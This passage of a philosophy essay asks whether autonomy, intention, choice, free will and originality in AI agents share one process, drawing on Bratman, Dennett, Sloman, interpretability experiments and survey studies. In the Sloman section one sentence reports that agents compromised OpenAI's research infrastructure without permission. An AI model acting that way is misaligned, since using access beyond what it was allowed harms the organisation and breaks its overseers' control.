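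Each version has a drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Role functionalists can say that a person and a Martian with quite different insides are in literally the same mental state. But if the nerve activity fully explains why someone winces, the more general property seems to explain nothing further. Realizer functionalists avoid that problem but must accept that "pain" names different states in the person and the Martian. For the same reason, a defender who chooses the realizer version can hope for at most one process in each kind of system, and "intention" may name one thing in people and another in the bug-fixing agent.

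### An agent made of four parts

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has four parts. The model is the trained network, and the memory is a file that holds the request and the agent's notes. The planner is a short program that asks the model for candidate steps, has the model score them, picks the best and starts the next round. The permissions are a list of what the agent may do without asking. Altering one part at a time would probably have these effects:

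| Alteration | Intention | Choice | Self-direction | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a weaker model | Same request on file, but the agent follows it less reliably | Scores are less accurate | Little change | Fewer good new ideas |
| Wipe the memory after each step | Lost | Nothing to judge candidates by | Steps continue without an aim | Little change, though old ideas may return |
| Limit the planner to one candidate and one step | Unchanged | Lost | Stops after each step | Fewer ideas, each as new as before |
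| Require approval for every command | Unchanged | Unchanged unless the programmer vetoes something | Falls sharply | Unchanged |

The model helps fill three of the roles, so it is the best candidate for a single underlying process, but it does not start its own next step. Wiping the memory damages choice as well as intention, although the memory does not do the choosing. Choice depends on intention in the toy theory, so losing intention disrupts choice even if the two have separate realizers.

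Self-direction may itself be more than one thing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish self-driven autonomy from authentic autonomy. A robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments is self-driven, because it keeps going without human feedback. A system has authentic autonomy only if its actions reflect what it has learned and experienced as an individual. The bug-fixing agent's planner keeps it going, while its memory gives it an individual history. Two copies with different notes might run equally long but make different repairs.

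Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested adding memory and tools. Coding agents now have both. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent's history to influence its goals as well as its actions, and a coding agent's main goal still comes from its user.

### Changing plans inside a model

Even if the model is treated as one part, the three roles it helps to fill may or may not share a mechanism inside it. Researchers can investigate this by altering a representation in the network and observing what the network does.

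In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they added a pattern for "green", it ended the line with "green".

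The planned word fills much of the role of an intention in the toy theory for the length of one line, since it forms in response to the request and guides the words that follow. "Rabbit" was also one of at least two candidates, so the same kind of representation seems to serve both intention and choice. But the model could still plan after it lost "rabbit", so the mechanism that forms plans is separate from any particular plan.

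Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They could read from the network's activations which way it would later push the boxes. By writing different directions into the activations, they could make the network follow a different route.

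Arghal and colleagues could change the moves of the grid-walking agent they studied only by altering every layer at once. If a network stores the same information in many layers, the smallest part that fills a role may be most of the network.

These researchers changed a plan or a map and measured whether behaviour changed accordingly. A direct test of the one-process claim would also require measuring whether the model worked unaided for longer and whether it produced anything more original, and they measured neither.

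### Bratman's case for a common core

The best-developed functionalist case for unity comes from Michael Bratman, who argues that one capacity for planning underlies several forms of human agency. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts with a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves many details open, and it has three jobs:

- it poses problems, such as how to get to Boston;
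- it rules out conflicting options, such as a ticket to Paris;
- it resists reconsideration unless new information arrives.

A desire has no such role. Someone can want to be in Boston and in Paris on the same day, but cannot sensibly plan to be in both.

Bratman then explains shared action in terms of plans of this kind. Suppose two people plan to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends their detailed plans to fit together. Each will keep the intention only if the other does, and all this is common knowledge between them. The ordinary pressure to make one's plans consistent and workable then leads each traveller to help the other, for instance with the luggage. Bratman concludes that people do not need a fundamentally different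 kind of intention to act together.

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) extends the argument to self-governance. Bratman wants to explain it without assuming a little person in the head who makes the decisions. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man decides to stay but later changes his mind, although he still thinks that neither value outweighs the other. He governs himself at each moment, since each decision follows from something he values. But his decisions do not connect as the steps of a plan do, so he governs himself less well across the whole period. Bratman compares the missing connection to the one between people who act together. His *Time, Sociality, Institutions* extends the account of planning to social rules and organised institutions.

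This is a strong case for a shared ingredient, but Bratman does not say that the capacities are identical. He claims that planning is enough for acting together when combined with "certain further elements", and he allows that some creatures may plan alone without being able to act together. An agent can also carry out a plan without governing itself at the time. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely, and his plan works by preventing him from governing himself while they sing.

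Bratman also gives sufficient conditions for acting together, and allows that different psychological mechanisms might perform the same function. In Lewis's terms, he describes a role that may have several realizers. His theory does not try to explain originality.

Programmers put the theory to use. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack outlined a design for agents with limited time to think, and in the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed what became known as belief-desire-intention systems. Such a system repeats a cycle:

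1. It updates its beliefs from what it senses.
2. It lists the plans that would serve its goals, given those beliefs.
3. It adopts one of them as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step, and drops the intention once it has succeeded or become impossible.

Lewis's method is easy to apply to these systems because programmers typically store beliefs, goals and intentions as separate data. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff varied how often simulated agents reconsidered their intentions. Agents that seldom reconsidered performed better when their world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered more often performed better when it changed fast. The researchers could therefore adjust commitment to a plan on its own. The classic systems also chose their plans from a library that programmers had written, so they could follow through on a plan without inventing one.

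### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rejects the idea that agency is a single property. He describes each system by a profile on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness: it seeks certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them;
- autonomy: it acts without anyone setting it going and, at a higher level, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in;
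- efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to act on its output;
- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality: it acts for reasons, which for Dung probably means having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons.

Dung considers goal-directedness basic to agency. A robot that moves at random needs no help and may knock things over, but he does not count it as an agent because its movements serve no purpose. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores high on every dimension except efficacy. A language model without tools also lacks efficacy, because someone else has to act on the text it writes.

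Even so, one mechanism might produce both planning and intentionality in a particular agent. Locked-in syndrome is better evidence about mechanisms, since it usually results from brainstem damage that prevents movement but leaves thought intact.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities, from representing the environment to learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of them to a low degree. They nevertheless think the seven form a connected "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal as circumstances change. Capacities can work together in this way and still be separate, like a bicycle's wheels, chain and brakes.

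*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and defines agency by a single essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. This definition would unify agency, but it would not by itself explain why a system with that ability also works unsupervised or produces anything new.

### Butlin on reinforcement learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs to individual inputs, usually from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards over a whole series of actions. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

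For example, the bug-fixing agent may add a line of code that prints the date at each step, which shows where the date goes wrong but doesn't fix it. An agent rewarded for the finished repair can learn to add such lines because they help it complete repairs. An agent trained only to copy programmers' edits may also add them, but it learned to do so because programmers did. On Butlin's account, only the first agent's training gives it goals, even if both agents make the same edits. Language-model agents often go through both kinds of training, so they don't fit neatly into either category.

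According to Dung, Butlin later argued that some reinforcement learners, the model-based ones, also act for reasons. These learners represent what each action would lead to and how good that result would be, while model-free learners only learn which actions tend to work in which situations. Psychologists test for a similar difference in animals by making a reward unattractive. For example, they teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food cause illness. A rat that acts with the outcome in mind stops pressing at once, while one that acts from habit continues for a while. Dung accepts the distinction but counts it as a difference in goal-directedness, because he thinks acting for reasons requires more.

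*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free learners can also have intentions. People often act quickly and from habit, which psychologists call System 1 thinking, yet they are generally considered capable of intent.

The Sokoban agent complicates all three positions. Its training was model-free, yet Bush and colleagues found that it forms plans and uses them. How a system learned is therefore an unreliable guide to what now fills the role of planning in it, so researchers have to examine its internal workings.

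### Five systems compared

Comparing quite different systems shows that a system can have one of these capacities without another. A random number generator runs unattended and independently of its surroundings, but it has no goal. A coding agent that needs approval for every command has a goal but very little autonomy in the engineering sense. Together they form a double dissociation between autonomy and goal pursuit. A system can also be original without choosing its own goal. Chai and Railton point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, made entirely novel moves, although people had set its goal.

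Comparing different systems cannot rule out that one mechanism produces several of these capacities within a single system. Defenders of the one-process view will naturally point to the theorem-finding model, which has most of the capacities to some degree. In the table, "autonomy" is used in its engineering sense, "free will" means functional free will, and "independence" means independence from surroundings. The last column describes a system like the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

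| Capacity | Thermostat | Chess engine | Random number generator | Coding agent that needs approval for every command | Theorem-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High: it runs unattended | High during a game: nobody picks its moves | High: it runs unattended | Low: it stops before every command | High during an attempt: it writes the proof unaided |
| Aboutness | Only if reliable variation with temperature is enough | Yes, in a modest sense: it stores the position and uses it to choose moves | No: its numbers represent nothing | Probably: it acts as if it had beliefs about the code, but the evidence from inside models is weak | Probably: it reasons consistently about mathematical objects, with the same gap in the evidence |
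| Goal-directedness | High: the goal predicts its switching | High: its moves serve winning | None: no goal helps to predict its numbers | High: its edits serve the repair | High: it keeps working toward a proof or a counterexample |
| Free will | No: it has two states but no control over which it enters | Disputed: it compares moves, but one can explain it equally well without mentioning choice | No: it has many possible outputs but no intention that selects one | Arguable: it compares repairs, though the programmer can veto them | Arguable: it tries several approaches and pursues one |
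| Originality | None: it makes nothing new | Sometimes: it can find moves that no one has played | None: its strings are new but worthless as ideas | Sometimes: a repair may be new, but most resemble earlier ones | High: the proof is new and valuable |
| Independence | None: past and present temperatures fix its state | Low: its move depends on its opponent's | Complete: nothing around it affects its output | Low: each test result changes its next step | High once it has the problem: it needs no further input |

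## Deflationary accounts on which no single process lies behind the words

A functionalist who opens up the theorem-finding model expects to find something inside that fills the role of an intention or a choice. On a deflationary account there may be nothing of the kind to find, because calling something an agent is a useful description and does not report a special inner process. Deflationists disagree about what such a description depends on:

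- a pattern in the system's behaviour;
- choices that an investigator makes before measuring anything;
- the responses of the people who observe the system;
- many smaller distinctions that a single word runs together.

### Patterns in dots and in behaviour

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a panel of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but the panel can often be sent exactly in fewer bits by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions.

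How much the rule saves depends on the noise. If a share p of the dots is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Listing the exceptions takes 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. The rule takes only a few dozen more, so the bars are still a real pattern at 25%. At 50%, listing the exceptions takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so the rule saves nothing.

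Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns in behaviour. He compares them to centres of gravity, which engineers need even though nobody can find one by taking an object apart. He thinks such abstractions must be useful as well as exactly defined. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is exactly defined but useless.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell is on or off, and its state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells that plays chess against itself. Someone who knows how to read the display can then predict much of what comes next by working out White's best move, instead of calculating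 the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction works even though the grid contains only cells that follow one rule.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs could be real only if the pattern seen in behaviour also existed, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees, because he thinks a great many small causes can produce orderly behaviour without any single process having the same order. He quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but valued it for describing an order that is present whenever people act with intentions.

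So Dennett's account supports the one-process claim only at the level of description. A predictor who says that the bug-fixing agent wants the test to pass, believes the function is faulty and is choosing between two repairs uses one vocabulary throughout, but that doesn't show how many mechanisms are at work. Even the unity of description is incomplete. Dennett remarks that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. Someone watching the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture could have predicted that it would keep looking for a proof or a counterexample, but not which number systems it would use, and that choice was the original part of its work.

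The same behaviour can also contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated one that has fewer errors but takes more work to calculate. Both get rich, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right. Similarly, one observer may predict what the bug-fixing agent does from its beliefs and goals, and another from the rule that it edits the file named in the error message. Both have found real patterns if their predictions are better than chance.

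List goes further and thinks the success of an explanation is evidence of a real capacity. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. If he is right, the patterns are evidence of something in the system, but not necessarily of a single thing. The same licence may cover cars and lorries, and a person can lose the ability to drive a lorry but still be able to drive a car.

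### One thermostat and four choices

Dennett treats the choice of stance as a choice about how to predict. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that an investigator has to make four choices before saying whether a system is an agent at all. They call the four together a reference frame. They start from conditions close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and claim that each one depends on a choice of its own. The thermostat shows how:

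- **Boundary.** The system might be the metal strip and its switch, or those two and the boiler, or all of these and the householder who sets the temperature. With the boiler inside the boundary the system heats the room, and with the boiler outside it only closes a circuit.
- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its fall, but a bird is the source of its wingbeats. For the thermostat, the answer depends on which causes the investigator writes down. If they are only the room's temperature and the boiler, cold air makes the boiler fire. If they also include the temperature at which the strip closes the switch, part of the cause lies inside the thermostat.
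- **Goal.** The thermostat might aim to keep the room at 20 degrees, to close a circuit whenever the strip bends, or to burn gas. Behaviour does not settle which goal a system has, so the investigator needs some further principle, such as preferring the simplest goal or the one that predicts best.
- **Adaptation.** The switch changes when the temperature does, which looks adaptive. But the rule that connects them never changes, so someone who reserves "adaptive" for changes of rule will say that the thermostat does not adapt.

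One could object that moving the boundary just means talking about a different system. Abel and colleagues allow that the boundary may be special in this way, but reply that their argument also rests on the other three conditions. They also cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning program whose boundary could enclose a whole neural network, including its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Even basic quantities, such as the best policy, can change depending on where the boundary is drawn.

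The four choices are separate, so changing one can affect whether one word applies without affecting the others. If the programmer has to approve each of the bug-fixing agent's commands, an investigator who draws the boundary around the agent alone finds little autonomy in the engineering sense. One who includes the programmer finds a good deal, since nobody outside the pair intervenes. Both can agree that the goal is to repair the bug. If the boundary stays fixed but a goal counts only when attributing it predicts the agent's behavior better than the rule about error messages does, the agent may lose its goal, but it works unsupervised for exactly as long as before. Originality would require yet another choice, about whether something must be new in history or only new to the agent.

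An investigator could still make all these choices so that either all the words applied to an agent or none did. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame and mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one candidate. If usefulness settled every choice, the words would share a criterion, but that would not show that they share a mechanism.

### Whether agency belongs to the observer

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that the frame view makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system, so agency could no longer serve as an objective feature of anything.

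A property can depend on a frame and still be factual, as speed does. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are facts about her. In the same way, it can be a fact that the thermostat is adaptive relative to one definition and not relative to another. The analogy is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, as well as quantities on which all frames agree. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work. Without that definition, two investigators with different frames can see why they disagree but cannot translate one verdict into the other.

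Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system processes information instead, and they distinguish three classes:

| Class | How the system treats its input | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | It reacts without memory, and one can work back from the output to the input, apart from noise | Simple reflexes, on/off thermostats |
| II | It changes the input irreversibly, by a rule that stays fixed | Memristors, "bang-bang" thermostats |
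| III | The rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity | Candidates for agency |

On this account, a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but being in Class III is not sufficient. One advantage of this criterion is that it does not rely on outward behaviour, which can mislead. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards.

But their classes also depend on a frame, because the investigator has to choose what counts as the input. Bang-bang control means switching something fully on or fully off, so it is odd that on/off thermostats are in one class and bang-bang thermostats in another. Perhaps Kagan and colleagues have in mind a gap between the temperatures for switching on and off, which gives the device a memory. Even so, nobody can tell from a lit boiler whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. If the simplest thermostat's input is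 the temperature, nobody can work back to it from the output, so the thermostat does not belong in Class I. It does belong there if its input is whether the room is below the threshold.

The bug-fixing agent raises the same problem. Its trained network, taken alone, applies a fixed rule to whatever text it receives, which suggests Class II. If the system includes the file of notes, the agent responds differently to the same failing test because of what it did earlier, which looks like Class III. But one could also treat the notes as part of the system's state, and then the rule for updating the whole would be fixed again. Kagan and colleagues therefore need to state a frame before their measure gives a definite answer, but this does not make agency subjective.

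### Turing on emotional concepts

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing called the idea of intelligence "emotional rather than mathematical". He meant that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, we are not tempted to call it intelligent. So two people may judge the same machine differently if one of them has worked out its rules.

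Turing described an experiment in which a poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or a person carrying out a chess program by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which. Proudfoot points out that this experiment tests the observer rather than the machine. In modern terms, intelligence would be a response-dependent concept, as colour is on some accounts. That would not make intelligence an illusion, because people can still be wrong about response-dependent properties, as when someone misjudges a colour in bad light.

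Turing called only intelligence "emotional", and Proudfoot extends the label to free will. On this account, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. Turing's writings offer some support. He said that people sometimes credit a computer with free will because it contains a random element, but that he would not use the phrase himself. He also thought that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and that a random element was not really necessary for this. A fully determined machine that took its choices from the digits of π could look just as unpredictable.

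Other remarks by Turing fit Proudfoot's extension less well. He allowed that people might really have free will without their behaviour showing it, in which case a machine's imitation would be "a mere sham". That would hardly be possible if being free consisted in appearing free. The philosopher Jack Copeland therefore reads him as saying only that a machine could imitate free will convincingly. Proudfoot's extension is interesting in its own right, but Turing may not have held it.

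If the theory is true, "free will" cannot simply name a process inside an agent, because no inner feature is enough without the observer's response. Intelligence and free will might also call for different observers. Proudfoot takes the normal observer of intelligence to be an average person who questions the machine about almost anything. The observer for free will is more like a teacher who has trained the machine for a long time without knowing how it works inside, so a machine could impress the questioner without ever surprising its teacher. If engineers came to understand a network completely, they might stop calling it intelligent or free even though nothing in it had changed.

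### Many design choices in place of one question

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked in AI, wanted to get rid of the question whether a system has free will. In *How to dispose of the free will issue* (1993) he argued that no single line divides systems that choose freely from systems that do not. Anyone who designs an intelligent robot in detail meets a large number of smaller distinctions instead, and evolution has probably tried both sides of many of them. They include these:

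- An agent may be able to hold several motives at once and compare them, or it may have no means of doing so.
- All of its motives may serve one top-level goal, such as winning a game, or they may come from independent sources, such as thirst and curiosity.
- The mechanisms that produce and compare its motives may change with experience, or they may stay fixed for life.
- It may be able to examine and revise those mechanisms itself, or they may change only as a side effect of something else.
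- The approval of others may alter its motives, or it may respond only to how things affect it directly.

A chess engine falls on the simpler side of every distinction on Sloman's list. A bug-fixing agent is harder to place. It can weigh a quick repair against a safe one, but both speed and safety serve the programmer's request. During the job, its notes change with experience, but its network normally does not. If it has motives, people's approval shaped them in training but may have no lasting effect on them afterwards. Sloman thinks that once someone has worked through the list, there is nothing left to find out about whether the agent is really free.

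McCarthy urged something similar in July 1988, in a discussion on the AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers. He found almost all of the discussion too vague, and asked how one should program a deterministic robot to reason about its own free will, and whether it could do better next time by working out that it could have acted differently, with a better result. In the same issue, Steven Horst, of the philosophy department at Notre Dame, argued that freedom can be understood only from the first-person point of view. If so, no list of design choices would capture it. Sloman's approach is more useful to someone building a robot, but it does not answer Horst, who doubts that the question is about design.

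A note to another piece by Sloman, *Four Concepts of Freewill*, adds that people also call someone free to do whatever a game, a legal system or a moral code permits. People constantly do things they are not free to do in this sense. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, for example, were able to do so without being permitted to. A report that an agent "was free to" run a command might mean that it was able to run it or that it was permitted to.

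### Giving up "autonomy"

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Fabio Tollon recommends giving up the word "autonomy", in both its engineering and moral senses, in the debate about whether machines can be moral agents. He is arguing against the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who applies the engineering sense to machines and reserves moral autonomy for people.

Tollon challenges the engineering sense of autonomy with an argument by Richard Alterman. In practice, a system runs, meets an error, goes back to its developers for repair and runs again, although engineers speak as if people first prepared it and it then ran by itself. Its intelligence is the product of both preparation and running, so Tollon concludes that "independence from human control" describes nothing at the level of design. He would rather ask in what way a system's behaviour is independent of its designers.

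That is a better question, but the argument doesn't show that the word "autonomy" is empty. A dishwasher also needs repairs, and it still washes the dishes unattended between them. The bug-fixing agent owes its abilities to a long collaboration between people and machines, but it may still work through the night with nobody watching. Tollon accepts that "autonomy" may be a reasonable word for how a system behaves once it is running.

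Tollon's case against the moral sense of autonomy is stronger. Johnson grounds moral autonomy in a human freedom that she takes to be incompatible with determinism, so anyone who adopts her usage has to settle the problem of free will before deciding anything about machines. Tollon also warns against inferring responsibility directly from autonomy. Suppose a person programs a drone with a target, and the drone then flies and strikes on its own. If civilians turn out to be at the target, the person made the mistake, even though the drone was autonomous throughout the flight. In this usage, the drone has engineering autonomy but not moral autonomy.

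### Acting without understanding, and playing a part

The philosopher Luciano Floridi still uses the word "agent" but requires very little for something to count as one. In 2023 he argued that language models can act successfully without needing to understand or reflect. If he is right, artificial agents can have agency without intentionality, so the two cannot be one process.

Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes this on two grounds. The first is that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only together with a user who understood what to ask for and what to correct, so the acting system as a whole, user included, did contain intelligence. This was a fair description of chatbots in 2023. It fits current agents much less well because they plan, test and correct their own work for hours, although someone usually still makes the first request.

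The other ground is that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. He and Jeff Sanders had defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it, and accepted that by this definition a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "cause" or "force" would then do just as well. This seems right, and it makes Floridi's example weaker evidence, because agency without understanding is easy to find if earthquakes have agency.

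Floridi and Sanders also separated moral agency from free will, which they seem to have thought requires special inner states. List notes that they still described artificial agents as able to act differently if they had chosen differently. He thinks much of the disagreement disappears if free will requires only his three conditions.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two co-authors suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, when a chatbot appears to want something, the want belongs to the character, much as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has normally chosen one, but a chatbot that says so may not have. If the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also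 fits all its earlier answers.

This is a useful warning about language-model agents, because the same network can play an obedient assistant or a defiant one. One process, the production of text, lies behind both characters, but "free" cannot be its name if it also produces the servile one. The comparison fits some systems better than others, though. An agent that writes its object into a file at the start of the game, and consults the file before each answer, has committed itself to that object in every way that matters to the game. Shanahan and his co-authors also accept that playing a part can have real consequences. If the chatbot can send emails or move money, a character's plan to do harm is as dangerous as the same plan from anyone else.

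### Whether deflation supports the claim, refutes it or removes it

These accounts all hold that the one-process claim does not follow from the words seeming to belong together, but they do not refute the claim. The bars on Dennett's panel are a pattern in the dots, and one short program printed all of them. Some artificial agent's behaviour might also have a single, tidy cause. Dennett argues that the pattern would be just as real without such a cause, so predicting an agent well from the intentional stance gives no reason to expect one.

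On the frame view, the claim that autonomy, intentionality and free will name one process is incomplete until someone specifies a boundary, a set of causal variables and a test for goals. The claim might then be true of the bug-fixing agent in one frame and false in another. If free will is one of Turing's emotional concepts, that comes closer to refuting the claim, because whether the term applies depends partly on something outside the agent.

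Sloman and Tollon remove the question only while we use the old words. The same question arises on a smaller scale about their replacements. An engineer can ask whether the mechanism that lets a robot compare its motives also lets it revise them, and the answer will depend on how the robot works.

### Changing the state instead of the description

Experiments that alter a network's inner states are the hardest evidence for a deflationist to explain. Lindsey and his colleagues changed Claude's rhyme by editing the word it had planned, and Bush and his colleagues changed the Sokoban player's route in a similar way. If "plan" were only a convenient description of behaviour, there would be no reason to expect anything inside the network to correspond to the plan so closely that a researcher could change the plan by editing it.

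List's account of causal control makes the objection more precise. Changing a control variable systematically changes something else, as turning a volume knob changes the loudness. He holds that intentions can be control variables for actions even when the exact state of every neuron or circuit is too detailed to serve as one. The planned rhyme looks like such a variable. No one could have worked out from a record of the model's past poems which activations to edit or what would happen afterwards, and two models with identical records might respond differently to the same edit.

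The deflationist can reply that nobody denied that behaviour has inner causes. An experimenter could also edit the chess player in the Game of Life. Replacing the cells that stand for a queen with those that stand for a pawn would change the next moves just as a chess player would expect, yet the grid would still contain only cells following a rule. Dennett's mild realism allows a pattern to have a neat inner counterpart in one system and a scattered one in another. Arghal and colleagues seem to have found a scattered one in their grid-walking agent. Dennett adds that a system can conform to a rule without storing it anywhere, as the shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

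This reply preserves the general theory, but the deflationist has to admit that in the rhyming model "plan" refers to a state that researchers can locate and change. Experiments must then settle whether a word refers to such a state in any other agent. The objection still does not establish the one-process claim, because changing one planned word or one route does not show that the same state also governs an agent's initiative or the novelty of its ideas.

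## Whether people apply the words together

Whether "autonomous" and "free" mean the same thing depends on how people use the words. Researchers can edit a network to find out whether "plan" refers to a state inside it, but they can't answer this question that way. Psychologists study how people use the words by describing an agent to volunteers and asking which capacities it has.

If two words have the same meaning, someone who applies one to an agent should also apply the other, so applying only one is evidence that the meanings differ. Applying both is weaker evidence that the meanings are the same. Someone may call a robot both intentional and free only because she thinks the two capacities go together, just as she would expect a horse with a heart to have kidneys.

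These studies therefore test one of the four readings of the one-process claim, the one about meaning. They provide almost no evidence about mechanisms, since words that differ in meaning can still name the same thing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may also credit a machine with intentions because of their own readiness to interpret it. Their answers would be stronger evidence if free will were what Turing called an emotional concept, since observers' responses would then help determine who has it.

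### Choice, intention and free will

Brown University (2014) describes two experiments by Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle on what people look for when they call an agent free. In the first, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents: an ordinary person, a person whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an AI in a human body, or an advanced robot. They rated how much blame the agent deserved for each of seven transgressions, then answered questions about its capacities and whether it had a soul.

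The volunteers generally thought that the person without control had a soul but no free will, and that the cyborg had free will but no soul. The ability to choose intentionally, together with freedom from other people's control, best predicted a judgment of free will. The second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four agents that covered every combination of having a soul and being able to choose. Having a soul contributed only 7% to predicting free will and nothing to predicting blame, although 68% of the volunteers believed in souls.

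Intention, choice and independence from others thus seem to be part of the everyday idea of free will. But Monroe and his co-authors tested the effect of choice separately from that of having a soul, and did not separate choice from intention. To do that, they would have needed an agent who forms intentions under someone else's control, such as the bank clerk at gunpoint. Their results show what people look for in a free agent, but not whether people regard these things as one capacity or several.

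### Robots that feel

*Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,596 participants, who took free will to mean unconstrained conscious choice. Participants attributed less free will to agents without a soul, but only because they thought such agents were less able to make conscious decisions.

Joshua Shepherd had already tested the role of consciousness with imaginary robots that look, talk and act just like people. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that the robots were conscious, but not if they had read that the robots weren't conscious. However, Shepherd's conscious robots also "consciously deliberate about what to do", so the description changed how the robots decide as well as what they feel.

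In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out which part of consciousness matters when people attribute free will. In their first study, 324 students read about either humanlike robots or people who behaved in the same ways, such as apologising for a spilled glass of water. The students rated the robots lower than the people on free will and on every other capacity in the questionnaire.

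In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or that they only appeared to. The students who read about conscious robots rated their free will about 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. Nahmias and his co-authors then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through other judgments. For each judgment, one multiplies the effect of the description on it by the number of points of free will that go with each extra point of it:

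| Judged capacity | Effect of the description | Free will per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions such as guilt and pride | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions such as fear and anger | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations such as smells and sounds | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to about 0.30, so these judgments account for nearly the whole difference, and those about emotions account for most of it. Describing the robots as conscious changed the ratings of sensation most, but these ratings had no significant link to free will. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people call an agent free only if things can matter to it.

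The analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers did not vary emotion separately from sensation, and a student who rates robots highly on one scale may do so on another. Still, the description had no detectable effect on how well students thought the robots could reason and act for reasons. If larger samples show the same result, people can judge one robot freer than another without thinking it better at acting for reasons, which counts against "free will" and "intentional agency" having the same everyday meaning.

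In both studies, some students read that the robots learned from experience, while others read that programmers had given the robots all the knowledge they needed. This made no detectable difference to how much free will the students thought the robots had. Independence from designers therefore seems to matter less to people than Kane's theory suggests, though the students may have thought of all robots as programmed, whatever they read.

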